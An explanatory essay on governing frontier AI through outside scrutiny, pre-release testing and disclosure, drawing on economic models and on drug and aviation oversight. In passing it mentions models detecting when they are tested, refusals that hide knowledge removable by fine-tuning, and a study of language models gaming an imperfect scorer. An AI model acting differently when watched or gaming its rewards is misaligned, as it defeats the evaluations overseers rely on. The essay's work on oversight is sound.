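# External scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency as principles for governing frontier AI

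## The three principles and the argument for them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models. They also run most of the safety tests on their own models and choose which results to publish. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, argues that developers are so opaque about how they work that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to judge whether the safety measures they report reduce the main risks.

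Proposals for improving on this keep returning to three principles.

External scrutiny is the examination of a developer's models, claims or practices by people the developer does not employ or control. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

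Proactive evaluation means testing for dangerous abilities, dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards before harm occurs. It can start during training. For example, a developer might test whether a partly trained model can help a novice design a biological weapon.

Transparency means disclosing risk-relevant information to the public, a regulator or another named audience. In 2025 Google disclosed in a system card that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an internal warning level for help with serious cyberattacks (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

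### Who sees what

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, name three audiences for the information: users choosing between systems, civil society groups pressing for better standards, and policymakers writing rules. Business customers and insurers have a more commercial interest, since they bear some of the loss if a model fails. Outside evaluators, the independent people or bodies who test models and review practices, need to see far more than any of these. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give the full report of an audit (a systematic check of a developer's claims or practices against evidence or a stated standard) to the company's board and in some cases a regulator. The public would get a summary or a version with the sensitive parts removed.

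How much an evaluator can find out depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes its grades of access from software security testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights (the numbers set by training) and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model's refusals hide. For example, a model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain knowledge about them, which an evaluator can uncover by training the refusals away.

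The same paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Even with access to all of a model's weights, an evaluator might not know how the developer had tested it.

They object that black-box testing can easily miss a fault that appears only on a rare input, because a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a small fraction of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have. Such access yields concrete evidence about the actual system, the methods still work when a developer changes the model's design, and an auditor can ask an AI system the same question a thousand times, which isn't possible with a company's hiring department. The paper also holds that the results necessarily match how the system behaves in practice.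 That claim now looks weaker, because Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them.

### The 2023 proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, argued that rules written sector by sector would miss some of the most serious risks from frontier AI. Its co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because particular skills sometimes improve suddenly even while a model's overall performance improves smoothly. Second, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Third, models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

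The safety standards they proposed contain all three principles in early form. Developers would test for dangerous abilities during and immediately after training, bring in outside experts, and use the results to decide whether and how to deploy. The experts' findings would go to the public or to a regulator. Regulators would gain "visibility" through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. A year later, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) listed tests for dangerous capabilities and external scrutiny among the usual requirements in proposals of this kind.

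Later in 2023, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues addressed the separate question of what makes external scrutiny effective. They proposed six requirements, whose initials spell ASPIRE.

According to the paper, evaluators need access to the deployed system with all its parts, the base model without safety training, older and smaller models in the same family, and information about the training data. They also need to be able to fine-tune the model. Each kind of access can also expose the model, or the know-how behind it, to leaks. The paper favours "structured access", in which evaluators work through a controlled cloud interface and never hold a copy of the model.

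A searching attitude is harder to put in a contract. The results of standard tests are easy to compare, but developers can easily game the tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Evaluators should try to "break" a model, by making it misbehave, and to "stretch" it, by finding the most it can do. The paper likens them more to scientists than to auditors. It also calls for legal protection for work done in good faith, because evaluators who fear a lawsuit will run only the standard tests.

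Proportionality means that scrutiny should grow with risk. But nobody knows how risky a model is until someone has tested it, so the proposal is to base the initial level of scrutiny on predictions from earlier models and adjust it as results come in.

Independence requires the developer to give up some control over who does the checking and who pays them, what they may ask and which methods they may use, what they may see, and what happens to their findings. A developer that controls only what the checkers may see can still, in practice, veto their work.

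"Resources" means time, money and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release, and the paper recommended at least that much for the frontier models of 2023. A fixed period looks less adequate now. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers change their systems constantly, so an accurate conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Expertise is the last requirement, and no single team can meet it. Knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, may be confined to a few government bodies, and an evaluator cannot easily hire from them.

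### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety. The same month, he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a report on what the state should do instead. The final version, published in June 2025, backs no particular bill, and its motto is "trust but verify".

"Trust" means that policy should draw on what developers know, because they understand their technology better than anyone. "Verify" means that their claims should be independently confirmed. Bommasani and colleagues support the need for verification with the history of tobacco and oil companies, whose private research contradicted their public statements, but say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also distinguish second parties, such as contractors the developer hires to test a model,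 from third parties, who have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer and are far more numerous and varied than any hired team. Many discussions blur this distinction. By this standard, much of what developers describe as external testing is not fully independent.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the principles can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Developers know more than others about their systems.
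2. Their interests can diverge from the public's.
3. Some harms are too large to learn from afterwards.
4. Outsiders can check developers at a bearable cost.

If all four premises hold, developers should disclose what they know about risk, outsiders should check it, and testing should happen before harm occurs. Some of the premises are much better supported than others.

Developers know more than outsiders about what happens inside their companies, because outsiders cannot see the training data, the internal test results or the models used only in-house. According to Fortune (2026), most of the expertise in frontier AI safety is also inside the companies. The gap is narrower for models already on the market, and outsiders sometimes know more. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues give the example of a user who, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, found a string of characters that made it malfunction.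 Disclosure helps only with what the developer knows and has withheld, so finding what nobody knows yet takes more testing by more people.

The premise would gain support if evaluators with deep access regularly learned things that changed their view of a model's risk, and would matter much less if they kept reaching the same conclusions as careful readers of the public documents. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, aims for the second outcome, proposing that readers of a developer's public risk report should reach a similar overall judgement to someone who had seen everything.

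The claim that interests can diverge does not require anyone to lie. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product ships on time, as well as groupthink, which can mislead well-intentioned people. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence of divergence, since late or missing documents don't show that a developer hid a danger. Stronger evidence would be a pattern in which developers' own risk assessments were more favorable than independent assessments of the same models. Customers, insurers and courts also give developers selfish reasons to be careful, and if those pressures proved strong enough, the divergence would shrink. But the claim would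 still be hard to refute, because it is only that interests *can* diverge.

The case for testing early rests on the premise about large harms. Brundage and colleagues observe that in many other industries strict oversight began only after a major disaster. If AI accidents stay small and correctable, society could keep learning that way, and the approach has some merit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once remarked that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who quote him, agree that gradual release has taught developers a great deal, but they argue that some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, a developer cannot recall model weights once thieves have copied them.

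Tests that reveal a severe ability before anyone has misused it would support the premise. A long run of alarming test results with no harm afterwards would count against it, though not decisively, because the warnings may have led developers to add the safeguards that prevented the harm. Policymakers cannot simply wait for the answer. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that the California report relies on, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave it too late to act.

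The argument is weakest on the drawbacks of outside checks. Government testers have found faults that developers then repaired, which shows that such checks can be useful. But they cost money, can delay a release or leak secrets, and, if shallow, can reassure people who ought to worry. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models and so have a stake in the demand for audits, which makes their admission that the top two levels are not yet feasible more telling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists two central difficulties as unsolved: how to give evaluators deep access without misuse or loss of intellectual property, and how to keep them independent.

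The costs of audits also fall unevenly. If only some developers accept audits, the careful ones take on an expense that gives their careless competitors an advantage. If the law requires audits of everyone, large companies can absorb the expense more easily than small ones, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warn that regulation can strengthen incumbents. A serious leak through an evaluator, or a finding that audited models fail as often as unaudited ones, would weaken the premise that the burden of scrutiny is bearable. How much burden people will bear depends on the harm they expect. Someone who expects AI to cause ordinary product failures will accept much less expense and delay than someone who fears an engineered pandemic.

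### Why each principle needs the others

If a developer publishes a detailed system card that nobody else is allowed to check, readers still have to take the developer's word for it. The developer may omit the conditions of a test or soften a bad result, and much of the detail readers would need to check the card is legitimately confidential. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems.

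Suppose an outside evaluator sees everything, but its contract forbids it to publish. The developer may well fix the problems the evaluator finds, but customers, regulators and other developers learn nothing from the evaluation and cannot tell whether it was rigorous.

Even excellent checking and disclosure can come too late. By the time a model is released, someone may have stolen its weights, or the company may have been using it internally for months. Faults are also easier to fix early in development.

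Anthropic's framework shows how the three principles might work together. Developers above certain thresholds for computing power and for either revenue or research spending would test for four catastrophic risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish its own review, stating whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of such evaluators does not yet exist.

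### Evidence for later rules, or a substitute for them

Another argument for transparency is that it can improve policy over time. Legislators who know little about a technology are likely to write bad rules for it. Disclosure is less burdensome than bad rules, and it builds up the evidence needed to write better ones. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) makes this argument, proposing disclosure as an interim step to help policymakers judge whether further regulation is warranted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise favours "evidence-generating" policy, which combines disclosure with access for outside researchers and a system for reporting incidents.

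Disclosure rules meant as an interim step could become permanent. A government that has passed a disclosure law can say it has acted, and companies can point to their published documents when anyone asks for more. Critics call this "transparency washing" and note that disclosure alone neither prevents harm nor compensates anyone for it.

Later events partly support both sides. Several American states have passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support, and in June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go further, calling for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would revive accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.) So at least one of the main advocates of disclosure did not stop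 there. But the evidence Amodei stresses is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models. He does not credit the reports that the new laws require, so it is hard to say how much those laws contributed to his change of position.

Bommasani and colleagues take the charge of transparency washing seriously. In response, they recommend that disclosure be public wherever possible, so that journalists and researchers can use it, and that governments plan how they will analyse the information and base later decisions on it.

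## Economic theory of disclosure and inspection

For more than fifty years, economists have studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Their models apply fairly easily to frontier AI if the developer is treated as the seller and customers, regulators and the public as the buyers. Most of the models support disclosure and inspection, but in some models of technology races, openness between rivals can increase the danger.

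### Hidden quality

The standard starting point is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where owners know whether their cars are any good and buyers don't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and then the price that buyers will pay.

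In Akerlof's numerical example this destroys the market. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with a quality below 1, which average 0.5, and a buyer would pay at most 0.75 for one. At every other price, buyers would also pay less than the price for the cars on offer, so nobody sells anything.

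Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and one of them spends far more on testing and safeguards. If customers cannot see the difference, they will pay both developers the same, and the careful one bears the extra cost. Its only gain is a slightly better reputation for AI products in general, which it shares with its careless competitor.

The analogy is limited because the buyer of a bad car suffers for it, whereas much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who didn't buy it. A customer who knew that a model could help terrorists might still choose it because it was cheap. Making safety visible therefore helps only to the extent that someone with money or power cares about safety.

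Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the effects of buyers' uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A brand name lets disappointed customers go elsewhere, which gives sellers a reason to prevent everyday faults but does little to prevent a disaster that may happen only once. Licensing, also on his list, is closer to what advocates of external scrutiny want.

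Markets may still reward some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI model and bear some of the cost when it fails. The provider can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among those businesses generally increases the provider's spending on safety. Audits and fines increase it further, but they reduce the profits from using AI and so might slow its adoption. The analysis assumes that the businesses are identical. For the mechanism to work, the businesses must also be able to tell which AI models are safer, which is the difficulty that disclosure and inspection are meant to address.

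### Why silence should look bad

A careful developer can respond to the lemons problem by proving that it is careful. Under some conditions, this leads other developers, one after another, to prove how careful they are.

In a simple example, five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. Customers know the range of scores but not which developer has which, and they pay each developer an amount equal to the score they expect it to have.

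If nobody discloses, customers value every developer at the average score, 3. The developers at 4 and 5 do better by proving their scores. Customers can then infer that the remaining developers score 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2, so the developer at 3 discloses as well. That leaves two developers with an average of 1.5, so the one at 2 discloses. The developer at 1 gains nothing by disclosing, but customers can now infer its score.

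Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Buyers in the model assume that he withholds only unfavourable facts, so his best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

If the result held in the AI industry, a disclosure law would be unnecessary, because customers would treat a missing system card as bad news and every developer except the worst would publish one.

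### How unravelling fails

Suppose disclosure costs each developer 1.2. When all stay silent, each is valued at 3, so the developer at 5 discloses and keeps 3.8. The average among those still silent drops to 2.5, so the developer at 4 discloses and keeps 2.8. The remaining three average 2. The developer at 3 would keep only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as do those at 2 and 1.

Robert Verrecchia analysed such costs in 1983. They include "proprietary" costs, the losses a firm suffers when rivals learn from what it publishes. A detailed account of how a developer drew out and then suppressed a dangerous ability could help a competitor. When disclosure is costly, a customer cannot tell whether a silent developer is the respectable one at 3 or the bad one at 1.

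More developers would disclose if the cost of disclosure were lower. At a cost of 0.8, the developer at 3 would also disclose, and at any cost below 0.5, every developer except the worst would. A developer may face a much lower cost if it can show sensitive details to an auditor and publish only the conclusion than if it must publish everything.

The outcome also depends on what customers expect. If the cost is again 1.2 but customers already assume that only the two worst developers keep quiet, they value a silent developer at 1.5. The developer at 3 then prefers to disclose, which leaves it with 1.8. This outcome and the earlier one at the same cost are both stable. An industry with a strong habit of disclosure might therefore keep it up, even though the same companies would never have reached it starting from silence.

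Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure may also fail when outsiders don't know whether a firm has any information to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each score from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has tested its models. The five untested developers have nothing to report, and outsiders can't tell them apart from tested developers that stay silent. The tested developers at 1 and 2 therefore gain by staying silent, because the seven silent developers have an average score of about 2.6. Those at 3 and above still disclose.

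Economic theory gives a reason to combine proactive evaluation with transparency. When testing is optional, a developer that hides bad results can pass for one that never ran the tests, and a developer that expects bad results has a reason not to run them. If every developer has to run the tests, customers know that results exist and are likely to assume that undisclosed results are bad.

Readers also have limited time. In a variation on Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the available facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a long system card may need to be similarly sceptical about the tests it leaves out.

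Disclosure fails most seriously when outsiders cannot verify what a firm tells them. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can check even the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Without this assumption, all five developers will claim a score of 5, and customers will ignore the claims and value everyone at 3, as they did before anyone spoke. A developer's statement that it "found no dangerous capability" is similarly hard to verify because outsiders cannot see how hard it looked, but an audit can turn such a claim into evidence.

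### How much inspection is enough

Suppose a developer saves 10 by skipping some safety work and pays a penalty of 100 if an inspector finds out. Skipping the work is profitable if the chance of detection multiplied by 100 is less than 10, so the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter the developer.

The exact threshold depends on whether a cheat who is caught keeps the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models audits of the reasoning that language models submit, and assumes that a cheat who is caught also loses the gain. With the same numbers, and ignoring the cost of writing reports, the threshold falls to 10/110, or about 9%.

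The chance of detection depends on how often an inspector checks and how likely a check is to find the fault. Shallow checks that catch 8% of skipped work would not deter this developer even if they covered every release. Checking one release in four thoroughly enough to catch half of the skipped work would deter the developer, because the overall chance of detection would be 12.5%.

A saving of 10 may be far too low for frontier AI. If a developer gains 60 by skipping the tests and releasing ahead of a rival, the chance of detection must exceed 60% to deter this. Legislators could raise the penalty instead, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no one to collect the penalty.

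In the simplest theory, which economists associate with Gary Becker, only the expected penalty matters, so a 10% chance of losing 100 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing 1,000. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this on language models in training. An imperfect automatic scorer rewarded the models, and occasional audits used a more reliable score. With the expected fine held fixed, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. The trained model's win rate with a judge rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. Random audits were about as efficient as targeted ones. These results are at most a hint about how developers would behave, because a company with lawyers and shareholders may respond to penalties differently from a language model adjusting to rewards.

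Inspectors respond to incentives as well. If an inspection costs 2 and catching a cheat is worth 20 to the inspector, inspecting is worthwhile only when developers cheat more than 10% of the time. In equilibrium, developers cheat 10% of the time and the inspector, who in this example always finds the fault, inspects 10% of the time. If the penalty then doubles from 100 to 200, the inspector needs to inspect only 5% of the time to keep developers from cheating more, so inspections fall by half and cheating stays at 10%.

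*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to AI systems that check other AI systems. It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. Heavier fines therefore probably deter some offenses. A law that fixes the rate of inspection in advance avoids the paradox, because the inspector can't inspect less when penalties rise.

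### An auditor that the developer pays

So far the inspector has reported whatever it found. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may not.

Suppose the auditor makes a profit of 3 a year from the contract and expects to keep it for five more years unless it reports a fault. Reporting a fault then costs it 15. If the auditor hides the fault and somebody later exposes it, the auditor loses 100 in damages and departing clients. Hiding the fault is therefore profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 15%.

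This undoes the deterrence. An auditor that examines every release and finds 40% of skipped safety work would easily deter the developer in the earlier example. But if it reports only one in five of the faults it finds, the chance that a skipped test leads to a penalty is 8%, and the developer again gains by skipping it, even though the audit still takes place every year with the same staff and methods.

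Even without corruption, auditors differ in how strict they are, and developers can hire the lenient ones. If outsiders cannot tell strict auditors from lenient ones, they will trust both equally, so strict auditors lose business without gaining a better reputation. This is the lemons problem again, now among auditors rather than developers. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites work by Bova and colleagues that found declining incentives for vigilance in markets for AI auditing.

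Reputation can counter the incentive to hire a lenient auditor. A developer with a good safety record wants a strict auditor, whose approval is more credible, and an insurer that knows the auditors well will give less weight to a report from a lenient one. Hiring a lenient auditor would then look much like disclosing nothing. But this requires customers or insurers who can judge auditors, which is difficult in a young market with few past audits.

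Several of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose would change the numbers in this example. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit would shrink the 15 an auditor loses by reporting honestly. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which would raise the chance that a dishonest report is exposed. Cooling-off periods address an incentive the example leaves out, the hope of a job at the developer. Field studies in other industries have tried to measure how much such changes achieve, and AI evaluators already differ in how they are funded.

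### When openness makes a race more dangerous

In the models above, more information either helps or has no effect. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* that it can also do harm.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

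When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in ability between itself and the runner-up, divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, the leader picks a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The runner-up would have to abandon safety completely to overtake the leader, so it gives up. If the leader had chosen a higher safety level, the runner-up would have had a reason to try.

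The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, ability matters a lot (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, ability matters little (*e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about abilities, including their own. Companies that test their own models every day can hardly be that ignorant. The paper's suggestion that teams didn't know their own abilities was reasonable in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. For today's developers, the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Publishing abilities raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second, so the model doesn't support a general conclusion about whether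 publishing is safer.

The information in the model is about the teams' ability. No team can inspect a rival's precautions or hold it to an agreement about them, although Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could move the teams to a safer outcome. The result is therefore a reason for caution about revealing how close a race is, but gives little reason not to reveal whether safeguards work. In practice the two kinds of disclosure overlap, because the results of a test for dangerous abilities also show competitors how far a developer has got.

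*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best performer always wins. In its model, a state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is a "decisiveness" parameter. With a lead of 0.5, the state wins about 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 10.

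When states' abilities are public knowledge, those that find they are far apart compete less, but those that find they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

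Openness can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Under some conditions, both sides have an incentive to keep the agreement.

### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to have. In two 2026 models of that difficulty, a central factor is how quickly rivals learn about each other.

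*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, development ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by stopping alone.

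In their main numerical example, this happens when a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. The discount rate is 10% per unit, so a unit is roughly a year. Even fairly slow monitoring would therefore remove the worst outcome in that example.

That result assumes each firm knows the other to be rational. If a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, a modest increase in transparency, in the form of faster monitoring, could leave firms worse off than no increase or a large one. Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With slow monitoring, both may still stop at the same moment. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, each prefers to wait and see whether the other has stopped, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay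 falls below about 0.6 units.

Their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), bears more directly on outside evaluation. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and risk arises when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Both firms could keep pace with safety research, but each is tempted to speed up. A firm can do so in secret until it deploys an AI model, because only then do rivals see its progress. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development and the delay before deployment is six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed.

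How much the delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race however well they can see each other. When it is high enough, keeping pace is an equilibrium however long the delay. In between, restraint survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it with an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access to internal material, such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. In the model, the evaluator helps by promptly telling rivals about the developer's progress, which is close to the opposite of the advice one might take from *Racing to the Precipice*. The models differ because these firms can slow down or speed up in response to what they see, whereas the teams in the 2013 paper choose their safety level once.

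*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how to verify restraint in AI development. In the model, the time available to respond to a breach shrinks over the life of an agreement, so speed may matter more as time passes. In every version that starts with some time to respond, less remains after 24 months. A leader has longer to respond because a follower must first catch up.

### What would have to be measured

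Milgrom's model is a counterexample to the claim that companies always hide bad news unless a law forces them to disclose it, and the race models are counterexamples to the claim that more openness is always safer. But the models do not show which of their cases applies to the AI industry. The saving of 10, the penalty of 100 and the enmity of 1 are all invented, as is the industry of two identical firms that care about a catastrophe only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find restraint easier to sustain.

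Researchers could measure some of the missing quantities. They could plant faults in a system and count how many the auditors find, compare auditors' private findings with their published reports, or record how long developers use a model internally before anyone outside learns of it. It is much harder to estimate how decisive a small lead in AI would be. The probability of disaster at a given level of capability is the hardest to estimate, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it determines whether seeing a rival's progress sooner would make any difference.

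## How aviation, medicine, nuclear power and finance are checked

Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and finance have used inspection and disclosure for decades. Customers cannot judge for themselves whether an aircraft, a medicine, a nuclear plant or a set of company accounts is sound, and the companies responsible all have secrets to protect. All four industries have had failures that their checks did not prevent.

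### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The company had tested the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

Under the 1938 law, a company's application still took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly asking for more data. In other countries, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug, along with evidence that the drug worked. The disaster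 influenced when the reform passed more than what it contained, because senators had been working on the bill before the scandal broke. This helps explain why the law added a rule about effectiveness when thalidomide's problem was its danger to unborn children.

A company tests a drug on animals and then on people, and gives the FDA the results, along with unpublished data and manufacturing secrets. The FDA can reanalyse the data and inspect the trial sites. It keeps trade secrets confidential but publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

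Doctors can be misinformed about a drug even when the regulator has all the trial results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but a doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% were. Most of the unfavourable trials were either left unpublished or published in a way that made the results look favourable.

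Before enrolling patients in a registered medical trial, researchers publicly record what they plan to measure, so outsiders can notice if the trial disappears or changes its goal. Leading journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 American law required companies to register many trials and report the results. Many companies have still reported late or not at all. Registration addresses the problem in Ronald Dye's model of disclosure, where outsiders cannot tell a company that has bad results from one that has none. An AI developer could similarly announce its planned safety tests before it knows how the model will perform.

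Approval before sale also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the effectiveness rule had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year. Critics replied that the number was already falling and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner.

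### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Strict oversight usually follows a disaster, but Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders supported a 1926 US law that introduced some certification, because they thought flying could not succeed commercially until it became safer. The government tightened the rules after later accidents, such as the 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon.

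The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Each new plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA delegates much of this work to "authorized representatives", employees of the manufacturer who are supposed to act on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in similar circumstances less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

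The most detailed account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It shows that people inside Boeing had much of the information that the FAA needed:

- In 2013 an authorized representative agreed with a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, which Boeing feared would mean more certification work and pilot training.
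- A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the test, and didn't.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

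In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, and in a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA employees who responded did not expect the agency to address safety concerns.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the rules were at fault as well as the people. The case is a warning for AI because AI developers also run most of the tests on their own products. The employees who know the most may have good reason to keep quiet, and a company may be free to withhold its most worrying result.

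In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2020 Congress limited the delegation of safety-critical work and strengthened whistleblower protections. But government sign-off did not catch everything either. In January 2024, when the FAA itself was issuing the certificates, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) recounts.

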